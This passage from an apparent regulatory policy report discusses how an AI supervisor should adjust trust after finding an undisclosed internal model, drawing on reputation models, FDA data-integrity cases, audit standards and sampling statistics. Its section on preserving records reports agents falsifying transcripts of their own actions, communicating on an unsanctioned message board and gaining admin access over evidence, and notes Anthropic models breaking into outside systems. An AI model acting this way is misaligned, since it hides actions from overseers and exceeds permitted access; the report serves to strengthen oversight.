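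The expected remainder also depends on *d*, the probability that auditors detect a hidden system. With the original prior and one find, the expected remainder is 0.38 if *d* is 0.6, and 1.23 if *d* is 0.1. A firm that tries to hide its systems probably lowers *d*, so evidence of deliberate hiding should affect this calculation as well as the earlier one.

The formula assumes that every hidden system is equally easy to find, but auditors tend to find the easy ones first. Those that remain are harder to detect, so 0.81 is probably too low. Hidden systems may also come in groups, for example when one team ignores the reporting rule for everything it runs. The average is then a poor guide, because a firm like Larkfield will usually have either several more hidden systems or none.

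### Why liars usually tell the truth

In the example, 60% of a concealing firm's claims are true. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) offers a good explanation for why a dishonest source would be accurate so often. It models a listener who must repeatedly decide whether to trust an adviser with unknown motives. The adviser may be a friend, who wants what the listener wants and always tells the truth, or a false friend with opposed interests. The false friend also tells the truth much of the time to build a reputation, then lies when a decision is important enough to be worth losing that reputation.

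In Sobel's model, the adviser knows the facts, the listener learns them later, and a friend never lies. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the adviser is a friend, and that a false friend tells the truth 60% of the time. A true statement raises the chance that the adviser is a friend to 63%. A false statement lowers it to zero, and the listener should ignore everything the adviser says from then on.

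In 1992, Benabou and Laroque's *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* extended the model to advisers whose own information is unreliable, such as financial gurus and company insiders. In this version honest advisers can be wrong, so a false statement does not prove dishonesty. Suppose honest advisers are wrong 10% of the time and dishonest ones 40%. If the chance that an adviser is honest again starts at 50%, one false statement lowers it to 20% and one true statement raises it to 60%. A dishonest adviser can therefore lie, blame bad luck and rebuild trust. Benabou and Laroque conclude that dishonest advisers can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

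AI regulation is closer to the later model. Tests of the same AI model can give different results, inventories go out of date and firms disagree in good faith about what a rule covers, so honest developers will sometimes be wrong. The listener in either model always learns the truth eventually, but a regulator may never find out whether a claim about an internal AI model was true. Benabou and Laroque suggest that where people cannot easily verify what insiders say, it may be necessary to restrict insiders' trading, which can make lying less profitable.

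Both models also assume that the adviser is one person with fixed motives. So does *A Reputation for Honesty* (2020), in which the speaker is either an honest person who never lies or an opportunist who is free to lie. But a company may have an honest testing team and an executive who edits the team's reports, and its motives can change when a new executive arrives. When the supervisor says that Larkfield is 24% likely to be "concealing", the word refers to whoever prepared the claims in question.

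*An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021) suggests that people are too trusting of advisers who have told the truth so far. Participants sent and received messages over several periods, one of which mattered more than the rest. About 25% of the time, senders with bad motives told the truth until this key period and then lied in it. This strategy earned more on average than the others observed, because most receivers who had not yet caught the sender in a lie were not cautious in the key period. Ettinger and Jehiel can explain the results by assuming that three-quarters of the participants reasoned only coarsely about how senders behave.

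Professional supervisors may do better than experimental subjects, but they should still consider what a firm stands to gain from a particular lie. If Larkfield has reported accurately on eight modest models, that is weak evidence that it would report accurately on its most powerful one.

Honest advisers can also have a reason to mislead. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models a listener who suspects that some advisers are biased towards a particular answer. Anyone who gives that answer looks more biased, even if it turns out to be correct. A good adviser, who wants exactly what the listener wants, may therefore give the other answer so that the listener will believe her in future. If she cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information. No company's interests match a regulator's that closely, but a regulator who trusts a firm less whenever it reports a problem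 will similarly teach candid firms to report fewer problems.

The regulator can avoid this by assigning separate likelihoods to problems that an auditor finds and problems that the firm volunteers. Firms that hide deployments presumably volunteer the fewest problems.

### "False in one thing, false in everything"

Courts have an old maxim for witnesses who lie, *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything"). If the maxim were sound, the supervisor could disbelieve all eight of Larkfield's test reports without calculating how much confidence to withdraw. Associate Judge Harris traced its history in an appeal of an attempted theft conviction in Washington, D.C. Under the old common law, a felony conviction disqualified a witness. Perjury was a felony, so jurors had to disregard everything said by a witness they found had committed it.

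American courts at first told jurors that they must reject all of a witness's testimony if the witness had wilfully lied about something material. By the time of Harris's opinion, only Georgia still did so. Several other jurisdictions kept a milder instruction that lets jurors reject the testimony but doesn't require it. Just Security's *Credibility of Witnesses* (2024) reproduces one proposed for Donald Trump's criminal trial in New York. It applies only if a witness has "intentionally testified falsely as to any material fact". New Mexico's standard jury instructions include a similar text, but according to NMOneSource's *Witness willfully false may be disregarded*, a note underneath tells judges not to use it.

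Sobel's model is the best support for the strict version. In that model, an adviser who lies must be a false friend, so the listener is right to ignore whatever he says next. But ignoring a statement is different from believing it to be false. If everything a liar said were false, a listener could learn the truth by assuming the opposite.

In Benabou and Laroque's model the strict version fails, because honest people make mistakes. Using the Larkfield numbers, suppose that there is no ninth model, and the supervisor discovers only that one test report is false, without knowing why. The chance that another given claim is false rises from 6.6% to 17%. If the supervisor could prove that the false report was a lie that only a concealing firm would tell, the chance would rise to 40%. That is far too high for a supervisor to rely on an unchecked test report, but the other claim would still be more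 likely to be true than false.

A regulator could reasonably require both conditions in the milder version before greatly reducing its trust in a firm. Requiring intent excludes honest errors, which in Benabou and Laroque's model make it hard to tell from a false report whether its source is dishonest. Requiring a material fact excludes trivial lies, which are weaker evidence of whether someone would lie when a lot depended on it.

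The court in Harris decided that judges should stop giving even the milder version, because it added nothing to what jurors already knew and could suggest to them that the judge thought a particular witness was lying. The court quoted the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, who called the stronger forms of the maxim "absolutely false as a maxim of life" and complained that lawyers used it to win new trials over unimportant points. The defence in Harris also relied on an unimportant point. It wanted the instruction because two store detectives had disagreed about whether they discussed the case before the trial, which had little to do with who took the sheets.

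The maxim fits regulators even less well than jurors, because a regulator who doubts a test report can often rerun the test, while a juror has to accept or reject testimony about a past event.

### Where the priors can come from

The best source of priors would be random audits of many developers. Audits prompted by suspicion are less useful because they concentrate on the worst firms, which makes hidden systems look more common than they are. Random audits would also show whether the other inputs were reasonable. Under the Larkfield numbers, 8.4% of audits should find an undisclosed system. If a regulator audited 30 similar firms at random and found undisclosed systems at ten, at least some of those numbers would have to be wrong.

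AI regulators do not yet have results like these, so they might look to what companies disclose elsewhere. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 AI incidents to 21 companies listed in the United States and checked what each company filed with the securities regulator in the 12 months after the incident. The incidents dated from 2019 to 2026 and came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports. Companies disclosed only four incidents (1.3%) in a way that identified the event, or at most seven (2.3%) if disclosures of a directly related legal consequence also count.

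For another 278 incidents, the filings contained only general language about risk, and that language matched both the technology and the kind of harm in just 84 cases. The incidents that companies disclosed tended to have financial or legal consequences, such as the roughly $304 million that Zillow lost in closing its algorithm-driven business of buying and selling homes. To check for disclosures that their searches had missed, Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 of the other incidents and found none. That result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 7%, but even then roughly nine in ten incidents would have gone undisclosed.

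Treating the 97.7% figure as the rate at which companies conceal things from regulators would be a serious mistake. American securities law requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, but no general rule required them to report AI incidents in their filings. Chincholikar and Chawla do not judge whether any company had a duty to disclose an incident, and they warn against reading their results as a sign of unlawful nondisclosure. Before any audit had found anything, a supervisor who used 97.7% as the prior for concealment would believe that about 40% of Larkfield's claims were false.

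The sample also differs from the population an AI supervisor cares about. Every incident in it was already public, so it contains none that a company successfully hid. Alphabet and Meta account for more than half of the incidents. The sample leaves out 243 incidents because they involved private companies, a category that then included OpenAI and Anthropic.

The study is more useful for estimating a likelihood ratio. If candid and concealing companies alike leave nearly all incidents out of their securities filings, an omission is about equally probable for both, and the likelihood ratio is close to one. So a supervisor who notices that Larkfield's annual report did not mention an incident learns almost nothing about the company's honesty. Leaving an incident out of a report that the law specifically requires is much stronger evidence of concealment, because a candid firm would usually have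 included it.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a similar result. It compared 1,901 incidents with what the companies involved had filed before and after them, and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2%. The two results are not fully independent, since some of the incidents come from the same database. The study also checked whether companies had disclosed the general type of risk. For half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type either before or afterwards. Filings covered the risk types of 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to public information.

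Companies seem to disclose risks that could cost them money more readily than risks to other people, which suggests that a supervisor should not use the same numbers for every subject. An AI developer may similarly be more open about theft of its models than about their effects on the public, although filings written for investors are only indirect evidence of what it would tell a safety regulator.

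Until better data exist, a regulator can use a range of priors. If the prior for concealment is 1%, discovering the ninth model brings the chance that a given claim is false to 10%; if the prior is 10%, the chance becomes 21%. The apparent instruction to remove the model from the inventory raises these figures to 24% and 37%, so the choice of prior still matters even with fairly strong evidence. But the regulator may not need to settle on one. If it would insist on rerunning a dangerous-capability test whenever the chance of a false report exceeded 5%, it should rerun Larkfield's under either prior.

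## Deciding which other claims to stop relying on

The 16% chance of a false claim at Larkfield is an average over all the developer's claims to its regulator. Some of the eight test reports deserve far more doubt than that, while others deserve hardly more than they did before the audit. A regulator that can rerun only three tests needs to know which three to choose.

The cause of the omission is the best guide to which other claims to doubt. The supervisor should trust another claim less if whatever kept the ninth model off the inventory could also have distorted that claim. Otherwise, the omission gives little reason to doubt it.

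### What claims can have in common

The simplest shared cause is a person. Suppose investigators learn that one Larkfield manager cut the ninth model from the draft inventory and approved three of the eight test reports. The supervisor might give each of those three a 40% chance of being false, the rate assumed earlier for concealing firms, and leave the other five at the original 6.6%. The supervisor would then expect about 1.5 of the eight reports to be false. Rerunning the tests behind the manager's three reports should catch 1.2 of the false ones on average, while rerunning three chosen at random would catch fewer than 0.6.

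A shared process can spread an error without anyone lying. Perhaps Larkfield's compliance staff build the inventory from a spreadsheet that teams sometimes forget to update, and the testing team uses the same spreadsheet to decide what to test. Then the statement "we test every model before staff use it" is also doubtful, although the tests the team did run may be sound.

Claims can also share a source of data. Larkfield may report that it monitors 99% of its agents' actions. If that figure comes from a logging system that never covered the ninth model, Larkfield calculated it from an incomplete total, and any incident count from the same system also leaves out that model.

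Incentives are harder to trace because the same incentive can affect people who have never met. If a team hid the ninth model because an assessment would have delayed its work, the supervisor should closely check other claims that helped someone avoid a delay. The number of staff who have completed security training is less suspect, since nobody gained much by misreporting it.

Shared causes also make errors cluster. The earlier 61% chance that at least one of the eight reports is false was calculated by assuming that errors were independent within each type of firm. If one manager is responsible for the errors, the reports in that manager's group are more likely to be all sound or mostly false, so the regulator should rerun the rest of the group after a single bad result.

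### What a regulator can check without the firm's word

| Claim | How the omission bears on it | What the regulator can check for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Contradicts it directly | Little, without searching the firm's computers or its suppliers' records |
| Capability tests | Matters if the same people or process produced the reports | Most of it, by rerunning the tests |
| Safeguard tests | As for capability tests | The public version of a model, which anyone can attack |
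| Incident reports | Leaving out an incident is a similar act to leaving out a system | Only incidents that left traces outside the firm |
| Security claims | The hidden model may have sat outside the firm's controls | Present defences, but not past thefts |

Capability tests are the easiest to check, but a rerun still depends partly on the firm, which supplies the model. The inspector should confirm that the supplied model is the one staff use, for instance by comparing the files' digital fingerprints. A test can also understate what a model can do if the testers don't try hard, and a firm that would prefer a low score on weapons knowledge has a reason to make little effort. The regulator's own testers should therefore do more than repeat the firm's script.

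Safeguard tests measure how well a model's protections stop people from misusing it, so a good result for the public chatbot does not apply to an internal "helpful-only" version.

The regulator can test a firm's current defences by hiring specialists to attack them. Checking whether anybody copied a model's weights last year is harder, because the evidence is mostly in the firm's own logs, and the firm itself may not know.

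A regulator should be most cautious about the inventory and the incident record, since they are closest to the omission and hardest to check. Outside researchers could find the OpenAI agents' posts on DseWiki because the wiki was public, but they could not find the message board that agents used on OpenAI's own servers. After an omission like Larkfield's, a regulator should stop treating the firm's silence about incidents as evidence that there were none, even if all the firm's incident reports were accurate.

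### How the US drug regulator decides

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to decide how far to extend its distrust after a scandal over generic drugs. A congressional subcommittee began investigating the industry in July 1988. By the time the FDA issued *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991), investigators had found that four FDA employees accepted illegal gratuities from generic drug companies and that eleven companies falsified data in their applications.

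Several people who commented on the draft policy wanted the FDA to recheck only applications directly linked to the wrongdoing. The agency refused because it had just found that every company that had given gratuities to FDA staff had also filed fraudulent submissions. In most cases where it found fraud or discrepancies in one of a firm's applications, it later found them in others.

This is good evidence that false statements cluster within firms, though it probably overstates the clustering. The FDA was investigating companies it already suspected, and "discrepancies" may include careless errors.

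The procedure is now known as the Application Integrity Policy, and under the FDA's 1998 staff manual of the same name, it starts with an investigation into how far the wrongdoing extends. The manual counts an omission as an "untrue statement", so a company is not excused because everything it filed was true. The agency must decide, in writing, that the untrue statement was material, but it does not have to show intent. Data that are unreliable through incompetence or poor procedures count too, since a reviewer cannot use them whatever the cause. Leaving out Larkfield's ninth model would be a material omission if the model was important to the regulator's decisions, whether or not anybody meant to hide it.

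Before invoking the policy, the FDA generally looks for a "pattern or practice" of wrongdoing serious enough to cast real doubt on the firm's data. A pattern means more than one instance. A practice can be a single act or process, provided it affects something important to an application. One missing model would not be a pattern, but if Larkfield had no procedure for listing internal models, that might be a practice.

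The agency can then apply the policy to one, some or all of the firm's applications, depending on what the wrongdoing could have affected. If one person was solely responsible and could have affected only a few applications, the agency may examine only those. If only one application is in doubt, reviewers can usually handle it through ordinary procedures, such as rejecting it. Those procedures are not enough when the problems are firm-wide, such as badly trained or untrustworthy staff, or a lack of written procedures for checking data. In the FDA's view, such problems undermine its confidence in anything the company submits.

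Once the FDA invokes the policy, it defers scientific review of the affected applications while investigators carry out a validity assessment. They establish the extent of the wrongdoing, inspect the firm and review the firm's own audit. The deferral also covers new applications and lasts until the firm has completed an outside audit and a corrective plan.

One commenter objected that deferral amounted to banning a company without legal authority. The FDA replied that it could still approve an application once it had reliable data, so deferral was not a sanction and the company had no right to a hearing first. This somewhat understates the harm of deferral, because a generic drug maker racing to be first on the market may fear delay more than a fine. But separating reliance from punishment is useful because it lets an agency stop using a claim as soon as it has good reason to doubt it, and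 then take as long as it needs to decide whether anybody lied.

The policy makes exceptions for the benefit of patients. The agency may keep reviewing a drug that is medically necessary, promises a significant advance or has only one supplier. It also keeps reading reports of adverse reactions and can approve labelling changes that protect users. An AI regulator would want similar exceptions. It should keep reading a developer's incident reports and should not delay a security fix, however little it trusts the developer.

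None of the AI laws described earlier requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, so an AI regulator will usually have no review to defer. It could instead disregard a doubtful test and ask whether the remaining evidence still supports the developer's conclusion about risk.

The FDA seldom invokes the policy. Its *Application Integrity Policy List* names 11 firms, including the Indian manufacturer Ranbaxy, and five of them are out of business as far as the agency knows. The list shows no additions after 2011. In the most prominent cases of false data since then, the FDA has usually stopped relying on a particular laboratory.

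### When many companies rely on the same laboratory

Makers of generic drugs often hire a contract laboratory to run bioequivalence studies, which check whether a copy releases the same amount of active substance into the body as the original. If the laboratory falsifies data, regulators have to doubt products from many companies that may have done nothing wrong. Under its 1991 policy, the FDA considers whether a company knew or should have known about a contractor's false data, and whether the same contractor supplied data for other applications. The same problem could arise in AI if several developers hired the same outside firm to test their models.

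At Cetero Research's laboratory in Houston, chemists falsified documents and manipulated samples. In July 2011 the FDA announced that studies from April 2005 to June 2010 might be unreliable. Cetero Research (2011) found this hard to understand and said that it had discovered a small number of chemists recording inaccurate dates and times, investigated, and reported the matter to the FDA itself. CenterWatch's *Cetero says FDA's actions 'difficult to understand'* reports that there were six chemists, in a period when Cetero ran 1,780 studies.

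Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*, a ProPublica investigation, gives a less favorable account of the company. An employee, Cashton Briscoe, complained to Cetero and then called the FDA, and Cetero contacted the agency within a week of that call. Cetero also paid its Houston chemists by the number of test runs they completed in a day, and some doubled or tripled their income by doing extra runs. This weakens the argument that only six people's work was in doubt, because the pay system gave every chemist in the laboratory the same reason to cut corners.

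The FDA later decided how far to trust Cetero's studies by their date. In its *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies*, it told drug makers to repeat or reanalyse studies from before March 2008 and to obtain an independent audit of those from March 2008 to August 2009. It accepted later studies as they were. Dividing the period makes sense if the misconduct changed over time, but the final cut-off looks generous. It relied on Cetero's word that the problem had ended. According to Scientific American, the FDA chose that cut-off because the company had issued a written order on 1 September 2009 to stop one kind of misconduct, even though inspectors found deficiencies that continued into December 2010.

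French inspectors examined nine studies by GVK Biosciences in Hyderabad and found falsified electrocardiograms (heart traces) that seemed to come from one person instead of many volunteers. They alleged that at least ten employees were involved, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *GVK is 'respectful' of EMA recommendation and is working with customers* (2015). Heart traces do not measure how much of a drug reaches the blood, so a rule that rejected only the data known to be false would have left the studies' main results, on bioequivalence, in place.

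The European Medicines Agency (EMA) took a broader view. Its *GVK Biosciences* explains that the manipulation was systematic, lasted at least five years and involved enough staff to cast doubt on how the site conducted trials generally. This seems right, because if ten colleagues could invent heart traces for years without anyone stopping them, the site's supervision cannot have done much to protect its other measurements either.

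The FDA's decision about Synapse Labs, in Pune, depended on how the laboratory answered the agency's questions. The FDA had found anomalies in five of the laboratory's studies. Pairs of volunteers had almost identical drug levels over time, although these levels should normally differ from person to person. In a study that measured iron in the blood, the first three groups of volunteers would have failed the test, but a fourth group had results in the opposite direction, which brought the total within the limits. In another study, Synapse had replaced valid results with reanalysed ones, which turned a failure into a pass.

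The FDA asked Synapse to explain the anomalies and give any reason why they should not cast doubt on all its data. For several studies, Synapse recalculated the results without the volunteers whose data looked suspicious and reported that the drugs still passed. Synapse also said it had checked its other studies for the FDA and found no similar profiles. In its second letter, in 2024, the FDA pointed out that Synapse had also seen nothing wrong with the five studies the agency had questioned, which undermined confidence in its assurances about the rest. The FDA rejected the data from every study conducted at the firm.

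An AI regulator could use the same approach. It can ask Larkfield to explain the omission and look for others, then judge from the reply whether Larkfield can recognise a problem. If Larkfield insists it was right to leave out the ninth model, its assurance that there is no tenth model depends on the same reading of the rule.

A regulator can also limit its distrust to one type of work. The FDA rejected all the in vitro studies (those done outside the body) from another laboratory, Raptim Research, but is handling the laboratory's studies in volunteers case by case, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Finds Significant Bioequivalence Concerns in Raptim Studies*.

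### How many products were affected, and how many were bad

| Laboratory | Products affected | What regulators did | What they found later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cetero | About 100 drugs in the US, 81 of them generics | The FDA withdrew none; the EMA withdrew seven Cetero-tested medicines | No discrepancies in the first 21 reviews the FDA completed |
| GVK | About 1,000 forms and strengths of medicines in the EU | The EMA recommended suspending about 700 and keeping about 300 | No evidence of harm or lack of effectiveness |
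| Synapse | Over 400 medicines in the EU, and an undisclosed number in the US | The EMA recommended keeping about 35 and suspending or refusing the rest; the FDA required new studies | No evidence of harm in the EU and no safety signals in the US |

The EMA rejected the laboratories' evidence without concluding that the drugs were bad. It kept a medicine on the market if other data showed that it was equivalent to the original. About 30% of the products in the GVK case met this condition. EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2023) reports that fewer than one in ten did in the Synapse case, and that the EMA found enough data to keep one more after companies asked it to look again. National authorities could also postpone a suspension for up to two years if patients had no good alternative.

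The FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2024) was milder. Drugs whose approval had relied on Synapse's studies stayed approved, but until the makers of the generic ones repeated those studies, the FDA would no longer recommend that pharmacists automatically substitute them for the brand-name product.

Both agencies could act more precisely when they knew which products depended on which data. In the Cetero case, the FDA could not tell this from its own records because most applications were on paper, so it had to ask the manufacturers. An AI regulator could avoid this problem by recording, for every test report, who ran the test, who approved it and which tools they used.

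Evidence from before these cases is also fairly reassuring about the drugs. During the generic drug scandal, at least seven of the top 20 generic companies showed signs of fraud or serious manufacturing flaws. But tests of the 30 leading generic drugs, which made up 76% of the market, found them safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report on Generic Drug Firms Finds Fraud but No 'Poison Pills'*.

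The 21 Cetero reviews found no failures, but even if they were a random sample, the true failure rate could be as high as about 13%. They probably were not random, because some manufacturers had taken their drugs off the market instead of submitting new studies. For GVK and Synapse, the agencies mainly had an absence of warning signs to go on. Such signs can be missed, because a patient whose tablets are slightly too weak may never connect a relapse with the tablets.

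False records often accompany acceptable products. An invented study gives the regulator no information about the drug, so the regulator knows only what it knew before. If, say, 95% of generic drugs would pass an honest study, then 95% of completely invented passes would be true by accident. A Cetero chemist who reused an old control reading to fit in another run was probably saving time rather than making a failed drug appear to pass. The substituted data at Synapse are more worrying because they changed the result.

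AI regulators have less other evidence to rely on than drug regulators do. A generic drug has the same active ingredient as one that doctors have prescribed for years, while a new AI model may be able to do things that no earlier model could. If a developer fabricates a capability test, the regulator should treat the model's capabilities as unknown and test them, starting with the most dangerous. Assuming that the model must be dangerous would also be a mistake, though usually a less harmful one.

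### What auditors do when they doubt the managers

Financial auditors routinely rely on managers for things that no document can prove, such as that the company has recorded every transaction. When auditors begin to doubt those managers, two international standards govern what happens next, ISA 580 on written statements from management and ISA 240 on fraud.

The Australian version of ISA 580, published by the Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), requires managers to state in writing that they have given the auditor all relevant information and that the accounts include all transactions. If the auditor has concerns about the managers' competence, integrity, ethical values or diligence, the auditor must work out how far those concerns affect the reliability of the managers' statements and of "audit evidence in general". The auditor needs to consider the other evidence too because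 managers supply or control much of it.

The auditor has some discretion over how far to extend this doubt, but not over the statements about completeness. If doubts about the managers' integrity make those statements unreliable, the auditor must disclaim an opinion, which means declining to say whether the accounts as a whole are sound. Under the same rule, a regulator could keep using Larkfield's individual test results after rerunning them, but could not rely on the signature of managers who had concealed a model to vouch for the inventory.

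IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) treats fraud by managers as especially serious because auditors are more likely to miss it than fraud by other employees. Managers can often alter records or override the controls that would stop anyone else. The standard also requires auditors to investigate when people in the company give inconsistent answers or a document may not be authentic. It applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so audits for the 2026 calendar year still follow the older text.

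Ciferi, a website that compares the two versions, notes that the new one drops a reference to the auditor's past experience of managers' honesty. The change is reasonable for the most important statements, because Sobel's false friend also has a good record until the lie that matters. A good record is still some evidence of honesty, so ignoring it altogether would lose information.

### When to trust competitors less

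Larkfield's omission is evidence about other developers only if its cause extends beyond Larkfield. If a manager hid a model to protect a bonus, the regulator learns little about rival companies. But if Larkfield relied on a legal argument that one law firm gave several developers, or used an outside evaluator who also worked for its rivals, the regulator should check the claims that depend on that argument or evaluator. It can leave the rivals' other claims alone.

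A shared incentive is a weaker reason for doubt, but it can affect a whole industry. The Los Angeles Times' *Only 2 of 12 Generic Drug Makers Found Free of Problems* reports that the FDA inspected 12 companies in 1989 and found only two free of problems, both of which produced little. Some of the other ten had already admitted wrongdoing or faced accusations, so the 12 may not have been typical, and not every irregularity was fraud. Even so, treating the first few offenders as isolated cases would have been a mistake.

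How much the regulator should lower its trust in competitors also depends on what it already knows about the industry. Suppose it thinks the share of developers that leave internal systems off their inventories is equally likely to be 10% or 40%. Learning that Larkfield did so raises the chance of the higher rate from 50% to 80%, and the chance that any given rival has done the same from 25% to 34%. If the regulator had already audited 30 developers thoroughly, it would know the rate fairly well, and one more discovery would hardly change its estimate. AI regulators have audited very few developers, so for now a hidden deployment at one is a good reason to inspect others.

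An inspection also gives honest rivals a way to recover their reputations. During the generic drug scandal, the trade publication Pink Sheet reported that Biocraft Laboratories had received a one-page inspection report from the FDA and issued a press release announcing that the agency had found it "free of fraud". But a clean inspection is less reassuring when the inspection is likely to miss hidden systems. If an audit that detects 30% of hidden systems finds nothing at one of Larkfield's rivals, the chance that the rival is hiding one falls from 34% to about 27%, still slightly higher than before anyone discovered the ninth model.

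## Looking for other hidden systems

In the worked example, an audit that catches 30% of hidden systems found one at Larkfield, which left a 48% chance of at least one more. To do better than that audit, the supervisor has to rely less on lists that Larkfield prepared for the regulator. The supervisor first makes sure records are preserved, then builds a separate list of systems, compares it with the declared inventory, and randomly samples whatever is too numerous to check in full.

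### Preserving the records

On the day of the discovery, before anyone discusses what the ninth model means, the supervisor should ask Larkfield to stop deleting records. Many companies automatically delete logs and chat messages after a set time, so evidence can disappear without anyone intending it. The request should cover access logs, bills, internal messages, drafts of the inventory and every saved version of the ninth model. Where the law allows, the supervisor should send a similar request to cloud providers, because Larkfield cannot easily change their copies.

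Unlike bank examiners, AI supervisors also have to consider that the system under investigation may be able to alter the evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reviewed OpenAI's Hugging Face breach and found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts of their own actions. By 19 July, the agents also had administrator access to the software that held their message board, but OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. The reviewers thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, but could not rule it out. A supervisor should therefore ask for copies early and prefer logs that the models had no permission to edit.

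A firm can preserve a dangerous model without leaving it in use. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model behind the breach, which was sensible, but it meant the reviewers could not test it. A regulator could ask the firm to store such a model securely and agree on conditions for testing it later.

### Building a separate list

The supervisor then lists the systems that Larkfield seems to be running, without starting from the inventory.

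| Source | What the supervisor asks for | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Computing records | Each team's use of the firm's chips over the past year | Heavy use that no declared system explains |
| Cloud bills | Invoices and account lists, from the provider if possible | Accounts missing from the firm's own records |
| Access logs | Which models staff and software connected to, and how often | Internal models in daily use |
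| Procurement | Contracts for chips, data and outside testing | Projects that compliance staff never heard about |
| Staff interviews | Which AI tools each engineer used last week | Systems that staff know by informal names |
| Whistleblowers | Reports through a confidential channel outside the firm | Deliberate omissions |

Each source has gaps. Computing records are better for finding large training runs than for finding a small model that runs occasionally. Interviews work best when no managers are in the room and the questions are about the engineer's work instead of the reporting rules.

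Drug regulators find many problems through documents alone. The FDA can put a foreign manufacturer on an import alert, which lets it stop the firm's products at the border. More than 60% of the additions to these alerts for quality reasons in fiscal year 2024 were based on records requests, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. Most of those firms were presumably not hiding whole factories, but a regulator with few inspectors could reasonably start with documents and follow up with visits.

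The supervisor also needs staff who can read the records without the company's help. FDA investigators abroad have often depended on interpreters supplied by the factory. Mary Denigan-Macauley of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, told lawmakers that this "raises serious concerns about the accuracy of information being gathered", as RAPS reported. A regulator who needs Larkfield's engineers to explain the company's logs has much the same problem.

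### Comparing it with the inventory

Some items on the supervisor's list won't match anything in the inventory for innocent reasons. One model may have two names, or a team may have abandoned an experiment before anyone relied on it. Larkfield should explain each unmatched item in writing, and the supervisor can check the explanation against the usage logs.

The comparison also tests how well the search works. Larkfield declared eight models, so all eight should appear in records compiled without the inventory. If only six do, the search has found three-quarters of the declared models, and it probably finds a smaller share of hidden ones. Three-quarters is then an upper limit for the detection probability in the earlier formula for systems still hidden, though a rough one because eight models is a small sample.

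### What 59 clean checks can show

A firm may have only a few dozen models, so the supervisor can check them all. But those models may run tens of thousands of jobs a year, so it helps to trace a random sample of jobs to declared systems instead of tracing every one.

Suppose that 5% of Larkfield's jobs come from undeclared systems. A job chosen at random then has a 95% chance of being clean, and the chance that *n* such jobs are all clean is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. For 58 jobs that chance is 5.1%, and for 59 it is 4.8%. So if the supervisor checks 59 random jobs and traces every one to a declared system, the result supports, with 95% confidence, a rate of undeclared jobs below 5%. For any other rate *p*, the number of clean checks needed is:

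*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up

This is close to 3 divided by *p* when *p* is small.

| Rate to rule out | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The 95% describes how the method performs. If the true rate were 5% or more, fewer than 1 in 20 such samples would come out clean. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that Larkfield's rate is below 5%, because that probability would also depend on the supervisor's prior.

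Even if fewer than 5% of jobs are undeclared, they could include all the work of a hidden model. If the tenth model runs 1% of Larkfield's jobs, 59 random checks will miss it 55% of the time. Inspectors may also fail to recognise undeclared jobs they check. If they recognise only 80% of them, 59 clean results support an upper limit of about 6.2%, not 5%. The supervisor can improve the chance of finding a hidden model by checking every job above a certain size, or every job with unusual permissions, and sampling only the rest.

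Random sampling is especially poor at finding rare incidents. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) reports that Anthropic found three of its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. If each incident involved a single run, a random sample of 59 runs would have had about a one-in-800 chance of including one. Finding such incidents requires searching all the records for particular signs.

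### When the firm supplies the list

The arithmetic assumes that every job had an equal chance of selection. If the supervisor draws the sample from Larkfield's declared inventory, all 59 checks will come back clean whether the firm is hiding no models or twenty. The likelihood ratio is one, so the supervisor has learned nothing about whether the inventory is complete.

A partly complete list is more misleading because the sample looks like a real test. Suppose Larkfield ran 10,000 jobs, 600 of them from undeclared systems, and gives the supervisor a list of 9,500 that omits 500 of the undeclared jobs. Undeclared jobs make up 6% of the true total, so 59 random checks of a full list would find no undeclared jobs only 2.6% of the time. With the shortened list, they would find none 54% of the time. This can happen without deceit, for instance if Larkfield draws both the inventory and the list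 of jobs from the same neglected spreadsheet.

Before sampling from the list, the supervisor should compare its total with a figure from another source. If a cloud provider billed Larkfield for 10,000 hours of computing and the list accounts for 9,500, the supervisor should examine the missing 500 hours first.

The Hugging Face reviewers first worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of that set, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set. It chose these with a simple search for contact with the main message board. The reviewers then took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

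This was a good check because it tested one set of records against another. But the copy of the board also came from OpenAI and covered only one of the places where agents had communicated. OpenAI estimated that the copy held at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned messages on that software. The reviewers thought this plausible but did not investigate it carefully.

### Announced and surprise inspections

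Notice of a visit gives a firm time to find the right documents and people, but also time to tidy up. Drug inspection is the closest comparison, because the FDA generally arrives unannounced at American factories and has warned foreign ones up to 12 weeks ahead. *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (Sweeney, 2025) lists the agency's reasons for the warnings, including visas, translators, staff safety and the high cost of a wasted trip.

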